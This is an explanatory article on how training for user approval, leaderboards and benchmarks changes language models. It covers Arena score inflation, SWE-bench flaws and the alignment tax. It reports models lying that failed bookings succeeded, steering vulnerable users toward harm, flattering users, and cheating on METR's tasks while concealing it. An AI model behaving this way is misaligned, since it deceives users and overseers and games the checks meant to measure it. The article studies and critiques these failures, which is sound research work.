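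The time limits probably made the problem look larger than it would be for a careful professional. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. But chatbot users are often in a hurry too, and many know less about the subject than these evaluators did.

### Treating vulnerable users differently

Hired evaluators usually judge conversations that aren't about themselves, and the model has no information about them. When users rate their own conversations, the model's input can include information about the person giving the rating. Williams and colleagues studied how training on approval affects a model when some users are easier to win over than others.

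The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered four situations: a user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs; the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed; a user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time; or a user asked political questions that revealed their own views. After each round, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to favour the kinds of responses users had liked over those they had disliked, then repeated the process with the updated model.

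At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour that pleased them. The model learned such behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug users to keep using, agreed with extreme political views and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk customers out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

Real users wouldn't all reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so in the next version only a minority did. The researchers had another model write backgrounds for these users that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The other users had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they gave more sensible feedback. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged their harmful wishes while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The pattern persisted when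 the backgrounds didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

This happens because 2 per cent of users approve only when the model encourages them, while the other 98 per cent approve only when it doesn't. The model has to tell the two groups apart to get the highest reward.

Such damage is hard to see in an average. If a change affects one user in fifty, an A/B test like OpenAI's would barely show it, and the average might even improve. A KL penalty has the same weakness, since a shift of 10 nats in 2 per cent of conversations adds only 0.2 nats to the average divergence. Williams and colleagues found that the trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and that the therapy model with 2 per cent vulnerable users showed no difference.

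The researchers also tried to prevent the problem. Adding examples from safety datasets to each round of training did little to make the therapy chatbot less harmful, even when these made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and more often nudged customers out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

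When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This is hard to interpret because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

These experiments show that a training process can find and exploit a small group of users if it exists. They don't show how many such users there are or how strongly they would reward a chatbot for encouraging them, because the users were all simulated and the researchers had instructed them to reward the behaviour. Harmful behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

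### Winning customers, votes and clicks

Businesses may also train models to win over other people on their behalf. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

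For each item, the model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the majority's choice. A second method also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked each text against its source for false claims. The table shows the second method's results on items the models hadn't seen in training.

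| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

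Some of the false claims were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the news article said at least 78. The researchers also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and found that both models produced more of each after training.

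The paper's abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them look dramatic. The 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. That's a serious change, but more than 95 per cent of the posts still had no detected false claim. Qwen's increase in misrepresentation amounts to about four more sales pitches across the 1,024 test products. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two results come from different training runs. The sales gain came from the simpler training method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent.

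False claims can't account for most of the improvement. After training, Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of contests, but the share that misrepresented the product rose by only a third of a percentage point. Clearer or livelier writing could explain most of the extra wins. Llama's posts contained fewer false claims after training, even though the audience liked them better. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make false claims more common. In this experiment it usually increased them slightly, but in one of the six cases it reduced them.

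The study's obvious weakness is its simulated audience. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, calls this a significant limitation and notes that the twenty personas came from a collection of film characters. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the simulated result. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it doesn't test whether the false claims misled them. El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements or the posts on real people.

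### Can a warmer tone make answers less accurate?

In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. Some of the sycophancy may therefore have come from the change in personality rather than from a reward for pleasing people.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of a warm style by itself in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers with more warmth, empathy and validation. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same, and checked a sample of 50 rewritten messages. They then used supervised fine-tuning, with no rewards or ratings, to train five models on the warm answers: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen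 model and GPT-4o itself.

The researchers compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9.

The gap in error rate between the warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote around the question. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The average on plain questions was 7.43 points, so that range presumably describes the models and conditions that did worst.

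Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to rule out other explanations:

- **General damage from training.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smaller Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, and short answers contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
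- **Any change of style.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original to 13 points below it.
- **The training method.** Simply instructing three of the original models to be warm produced similar losses, though smaller and less consistent ones.

The comparison with the cold models is the most informative because it keeps the conversations and the method the same, though warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. The results on standard tests suggest that the warm models mostly kept their knowledge but used it differently in open conversation. The drop in accuracy is a collateral loss, since the training aimed only at warmth. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have missed it.

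The study shows that making a model friendlier can also make it agree with users more, even when the training data supposedly keeps the facts intact. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn both habits from human writing. The study involved no user approval, so it doesn't show that training on approval makes models inaccurate. But if users tend to prefer a warm manner, a thumbs-up signal could encourage sycophancy without anyone directly rewarding a false statement.

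### Would a lower weight or a longer horizon fix it?

One can still argue that user approval belongs in training. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company would have a hard time finding such failures without these ratings. The sales experiment also suggests that audiences mostly reward things other than deception. On this view, OpenAI's mistake was to give the ratings too much weight or to collect them too early.

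The argument about weight is partly persuasive, because the reward in the experiments with simulated users and audiences measured only approval. The results may therefore exaggerate what happens when approval is one signal among many. In the invented example of frank and flattering answers, training favoured frankness as long as the primary signal had more than two-thirds of the weight.

But a weight that works for the average user may not work for everyone. In the safer setting, where the primary signal had 80 per cent of the weight, suppose a user would give the frank answer only 1 point and the flattering one 10. The totals for this user are 6.6 and 6.8, so the flattering answer scores higher. Training can therefore teach a model that recognises such users to treat them differently. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, this happened even when only a small minority of users approved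 of harmful advice, and mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop it.

In its first account, OpenAI favoured the other explanation, that the feedback was too short-term. It said it would revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI published both of its accounts within days of the incident, without giving results for such a signal or explaining how it would measure it.

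Collecting ratings later should help when users eventually find out what happened. The customer with the missing flight will find out at the airport, so a rating collected after the trip would penalise the lie. Later ratings would help less with the customer whom the assistant talked out of booking, who may never learn that the tool had failed. Someone who received warm but wrong medical advice may also stay satisfied for a long time.

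Another difficulty is that a longer horizon gives the model more opportunity to change the user. In the experiment where simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, they gave their later ratings after they had decided. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but the incentive is general. If the reward depends on how people feel later, a model can earn it by giving good advice or by steering them towards whatever leaves them satisfied.

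There is little direct evidence on the effects of training for user approval over longer periods. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would do. Ten steps of a simulated conversation are also a poor proxy for a user's satisfaction over several months.

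Giving judges more time doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the reading task, one of the two reward models learned from people who had no time limit, and training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, from 41 to 65 per cent. Those evaluators did have a time limit, so they might have caught more errors without one. Rewarding correctness directly worked much better in that study, but it required tasks with known answers, which excludes questions such as whether to leave a job.

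## What do leaderboards and benchmarks do to the models tuned for them?

Only the company that collects thumbs ratings sees them, but other scores are public, and customers, journalists and investors use them to compare companies. Some of these scores come from votes by members of the public, and others from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Both kinds give developers a reason to tune a model for the score, and there are easier ways to raise a score than building a better model.

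A model's score can be inflated without any of its abilities getting worse. A student who sees the exam paper in advance gets a higher mark than she deserves, but she knows no less than before. There is far more evidence of inflated scores than of tuning that made a model behave worse.

### How votes become a rating

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players in sports and games. It gives every model *i* a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

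P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published ratings are the logarithms of the strengths that best fit the votes, converted to the scale used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the time against it, and a model rated 15 points above wins about 52 per cent. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

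Because the number of votes is limited, every rating has a margin of error. LMArena lists each model's position along with the best and worst ranks that the margins allow. In its example, any of four models could have been the true number one.

The contest also changes over time, though the method assumes it doesn't. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that leaves the site early keeps a rating based on the old mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests without notice, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. Arena has since promised to mark every retired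 model.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard, and each rating has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the top-rated version will look about 15 points better than it is. With 27 versions, the average overestimate grows to about 20 points. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, misleads people who compare the models but doesn't change the models themselves.

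Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased model versions from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena's leaderboard. Companies could test such versions under false names, see the scores privately, and publish only the score they liked. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs and concluded that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for.

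Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they tried the tactic themselves. They entered one model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, which Cohere's internal tests rated about equally, scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena correctly objected that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. But a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores can still gain several places by chance alone.

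The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. If one version really is better, choosing it is not a distortion. Arena's estimate, which counts only luck, is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a rating error of about 5 points, by the arithmetic of the ten-version example. The margins on Cohere's two copies suggest an error of about 10, so much of the disagreement depends on how many votes a version has received when the company makes its choice.

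New votes then reduce the advantage, because the company didn't use them to choose which version to release. If a rating combines equal numbers of old and new votes, a false advantage of 15 points shrinks to 7.5. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still allows private testing of several versions, but marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after the release.

Fresh votes don't help if a version is better only at winning votes. Companies can also use the site's data to learn what wins votes, since a company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent. Old prompts are useful because some return, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in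 January.

Arena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and put their share at 40.9 per cent. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download, brings the researchers' own total to 38.6 per cent.

### The Maverick that people couldn't download

In April 2025 Arena publicly criticised Meta over its leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement had advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", but Meta released a different version for download. The score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (announcement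 and statement both quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoji. In The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta's spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version was optimised for chat. The downloadable version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Arena tested it. A social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

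The 2nd and 32nd places went to two versions of the model with different tuning, so the drop doesn't mean that a model got worse. The released version still did fairly well on an index that combines many benchmarks, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time. Positions on different lists aren't directly comparable, but the 30-place gap between the two versions suggests that the experimental version's manner won it many votes.

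Arena's current policy makes this harder to repeat. A company that wants a model scored shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the released model differs.

### Correcting for style

Arena can estimate how much style contributes by adding it to the calculation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit treats the log-odds that model A beats model B as a difference between two strengths on a logarithmic scale. Style control adds a term:

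log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ · z

Here the two β terms are the models' strengths, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ describes how much voters care about that difference. For length, z is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The other style features are the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

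Suppose γ for length is 1 (an invented value) and model A writes 600 tokens whenever model B writes 400. Then z is 0.2, and A wins 55 per cent of the votes even if the two models are equally good. A would look about 35 points better without the correction, which attributes those points to length instead.

Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the calculation. Answers with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. With these features included, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank.

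Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has limits. It relies on votes people happened to cast rather than an experiment that presents the same content in different styles. If a model writes long answers because it explains its reasoning, the correction may take away credit the model deserves.

Style can also be valuable in itself. A chapter of the textbook published by Manning attributes Llama 3's high Arena scores to a more entertaining personality, and counts this as real value for users. According to The Decoder, Arena similarly defended tuning for votes, telling critics that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is a good thing. This is persuasive when two answers are equally accurate. But *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators in its experiments rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical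 mistakes.

Replacing the voters with a language model doesn't solve this. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that the preferences of language-model judges didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena added a ranking in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account. That month it also introduced automatic rankings by reward models based on its users' votes, but these models probably share the voters' tastes.

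Scores based on behaviour also have flaws. Arena also rates agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. One of its measures was how often an agent fixed a mistake immediately after a user's correction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

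### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Benchmarks with checkable answers take taste out of the marking, but their scores can still mislead for several reasons.

| Problem | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the questions or answers during training | Too high |
| Faulty tests | The tests reject correct work or accept incomplete work | Too low or too high |
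| Reward hacking | The model passes the tests without doing the task | Too high |
| Narrow tuning | The developer trains the model on very similar tasks | Correct for those tasks, but a poor guide to others |

SWE-bench Verified had both of the first two problems. Its 500 tasks are real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the task and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each task, and companies widely used it to advertise new models.

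In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required particular details of the solution or features that the description didn't mention. In one case the tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never named, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

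That percentage applies only to problems chosen because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If models could pass those 82 only by luck or memorisation, a model relying on neither would score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room left to measure progress.

Memory did seem to help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had probably added this parameter in a certain release. Faulty tests and contamination therefore make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage when a test requires an unstated detail.

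OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check, in the strongest cases, that its questions hadn't revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much that raised their scores.

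OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tasks had overly strict tests or unclear instructions, and others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

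The best-scoring model had reached 80.3 per cent, failing only 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 other broken tasks by the lower count and 105 by the higher one. It may have passed some because the tests were too lenient, and others through a good guess or a memorised detail. A broken task can therefore raise or lower a score, and its effect can differ between models.

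### When a model cheats

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

In June 2026, METR reported detecting cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The evaluation's result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

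| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting an attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It believes that the model's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of its rivals, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

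OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Unlike contamination, cheating may also be a problem outside the test, since someone who asks for working software could get a program that only appears to pass its checks. METR lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, partly based on incidents inside OpenAI. It doesn't establish that training on automatic checks caused these tendencies, and it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

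### How much of a higher score is real?

The cleanest test for memorised answers is to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, keep them out of training data, and compare each model's scores on the old and new sets. A model that memorised the old answers should do worse on the new set than a model of similar ability that didn't. If the difficulty doesn't match, a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder. SWE-bench Verified and its replacement, SWE-bench Pro, can't be compared this way because Pro was designed to be harder.

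The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose in eight months from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, or from about 170 tasks to 587. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, 482 are sound. The earlier model solved at most 170 of the sound tasks, or about 35 per cent. The newer one solved at least 338 of them, or about 70 per cent, even if it also passed every broken task. So even on the assumptions least favourable to the newer model, the success rate on sound tasks almost doubled.

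This assumes that the tasks OpenAI didn't flag are sound and that the models didn't solve them from memory or by cheating. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. A large part of the gain is therefore probably real for this kind of task. But a model can become much better at repairing faults in open-source projects without improving equally at designing a new program or understanding what a client wants.

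To reduce the risk of contamination, OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, with trained reviewers grading the results. This is expensive, and outsiders have a harder time checking a benchmark they can't see.

### Did any ability fall?

Testing whether tuning for a leaderboard harms other abilities requires models that differ only in that tuning. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of data, with a different share from Arena for each copy. The rest came from a general mixture that included mathematics, code and several languages. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

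| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. Arena objects that GPT-4o, rather than people, judged these contests, and that a fixed set of 500 prompts doesn't represent the live site. The experiment therefore can't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

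MMLU scores fell slightly, by 0.6 points for the model trained on the most Arena data and 2.1 points for the one trained on less. If Arena data steadily eroded knowledge, the first model should have lost more. With one training run per mixture, differences this small could be chance. The result fits neglect better than serious collateral loss, since the extra Arena data greatly improved performance on Arena-style prompts but didn't improve MMLU scores. Mathematics and code might have suffered more, because the Arena data replaced examples of both, but MMLU is a poor test of either.

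A knowledge test may also miss damage caused by a change in a model's manner. Standard tests mostly missed it in the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Meta's experimental Maverick also had a style that appealed to people, but nobody can tell from its votes whether it made more mistakes, because voters may prefer a friendly answer without noticing that it is wrong.

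## Why does training for one task change performance on others?

A language model uses largely the same weights, or parameters, to write fiction, contracts and code. An update that improves the code it writes therefore also changes, at least slightly, how it responds to a request for a poem. The poem may get better or worse, and with a simplified model one can work out which.

### How one update affects two tasks

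Training tries to lower a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does at a task. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of these rates is called the gradient, and the algorithm moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If g₁ is the gradient of the task in training and g₂ the gradient of some other task, a step of size η changes the other task's loss by about

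−η · (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and a developer trains it on coding with a step size of 0.01.

| Task | Gradient | Dot product with coding | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (in training) | (3, 1) | 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 | −0.10 |
| Explaining a bug | (2, 1) | 3·2 + 1·1 = 7 | −0.07 |
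| Writing a poem | (−2, 2) | 3·(−2) + 1·2 = −4 | +0.04 |

The model gets better at explaining bugs, although nobody trained it to do so, because lowering both weights improves that task as well as the one it was trained on. It gets worse at writing poems because that requires raising the first weight. Researchers call this conflict between tasks gradient interference.

A model can still be good at both tasks when their gradients are opposed. If the developer trains on code and poems together, the two gradients add up to (1, 3), and the same step size lowers the coding loss by 0.06 and the poem loss by 0.04. Coding improves more slowly than before, but neither task gets worse.

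The formula only holds for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. If the model already writes poems about as well as it can, the poem gradient is close to zero and the first few coding steps hardly matter. After that, the damage grows roughly with the square of how far the weights have moved, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the damage. If the training data contain no poems, nothing pulls the weights back, and the model can lose much of what it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

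### The alignment tax

OpenAI ran into losses of this kind with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters on example answers from contractors, and then with RLHF. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. But during RLHF, scores fell on four public tests: SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and a French-to-English translation test. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of other abilities caused by training a model to follow human preferences.

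Mixing in updates that raised the probability the model gives to its pre-training text greatly reduced the losses. The contractors liked the resulting answers just as much. This is the same remedy as training on code and poems together, with pre-training text representing everything the developer wants to keep.

The training also improved performance on some tasks that were rare in the training data. InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The same training lowered its scores on French translation but made it more useful to some people who don't write in English.

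It is hard to say how much the four losses would have mattered to customers. In OpenAI's sample of their requests, 45.6 per cent were for writing something and only 2.6 per cent were for answering questions about a supplied text, the task that SQuAD and DROP test. On customers' tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, the finished InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The finished models included the remedy, so these figures don't contradict the earlier losses, but they show that a public test can be a poor guide to how a model performs for its users.

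A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported results for Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful or more harmful. The researchers compared each model with its untuned version on seven tests of language and knowledge. The small models got worse, some of them severely. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their untuned versions when given only a question, and about the same when the prompt included a few worked examples. Both improved on HellaSwag, where OpenAI had seen a loss.

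RLHF had probably made the large models better at recognising what a bare question was asking for, which worked examples also show them. The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that it hadn't taught them new facts. Bai and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why RLHF on ordinary conversations improved the programming of models already trained on code. They say the answer to whether such training compromises the abilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), also found that modest changes of this kind didn't compromise the performance of large models.

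To explain why size would help, Bai and colleagues point to earlier research in which larger models were much less vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting. Part of the reason may be that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular gradients have a dot product of zero. For two random gradients in a model with a million weights, the dot product is typically about a thousandth of its maximum. Real gradients aren't random, though, and tasks that make opposite demands will conflict in a model of any size.

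Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in Anthropic's experiments. A reward model trained mainly to recognise one did much worse than chance at recognising the other, presumably because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training on both sets of judgements largely solved this, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions in which the two were mixed.

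### Uneven losses within one small model

Average scores, like those across Anthropic's seven tests, can hide large differences between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, looked for these differences in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. All the tasks concerned reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Yuan trained a model on 647 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In 447 of them, the better answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the worse one was a shortened version without its figures and dates. The other 200 pairs contrasted a request to the right software tool with a request to the wrong one. An extra term in the training objective also trained the model to imitate the better answers, which should limit forgetting. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds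 and tested each model on 160 questions per task.

| Task | Required answer | Correct before | Correct after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date of a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 |
| Tool use | Name of a tool and the details to give it | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels for a type of request | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

The lack of routing examples in the preference data can't fully explain why routing got worse. Extraction was also missing from the data but held up, while tool use was included and still got slightly worse. Yuan suggests that routing declined most because a single label is the least like the long analyses that the training favoured. With three tasks, this is only a hypothesis, and extraction may have had an advantage because many of its questions involved companies and sections that were also in the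 training data.

The kind of routing error changed during training. About midway, a fifth of the answers used labels the model had made up in the style of the five permitted ones, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end this had fallen to about a tenth, but the share of answers with a permitted but wrong label had risen to a quarter. The final scores of the eight runs ranged from 49 to 77 per cent, so a developer who trained only once could have found either a moderate loss or a severe one.

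Test scores also didn't reflect all of the change. Yuan measured the probability the model gave to each token of the correct answers. On average, this fell by about 14 per cent for extraction, 65 per cent for tool use and 77 per cent for routing. Although the falls for tool use and routing were similar, the tool use score dropped by 3.5 points and the routing score by 30. If a model always picks the most likely token, the probability of the correct token can fall a long way without causing a mistake, as long as no other token becomes more likely.

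The experiment covers one small model and three tasks with rigid answer formats, and Yuan trained only 0.034 per cent of the model's parameters. Yuan also didn't run a comparison without the extra imitation term, and so doesn't claim to know whether the damage came from making the worse answers less likely, making the better ones more likely, or the imitation term.

### Forgotten, or just left out?

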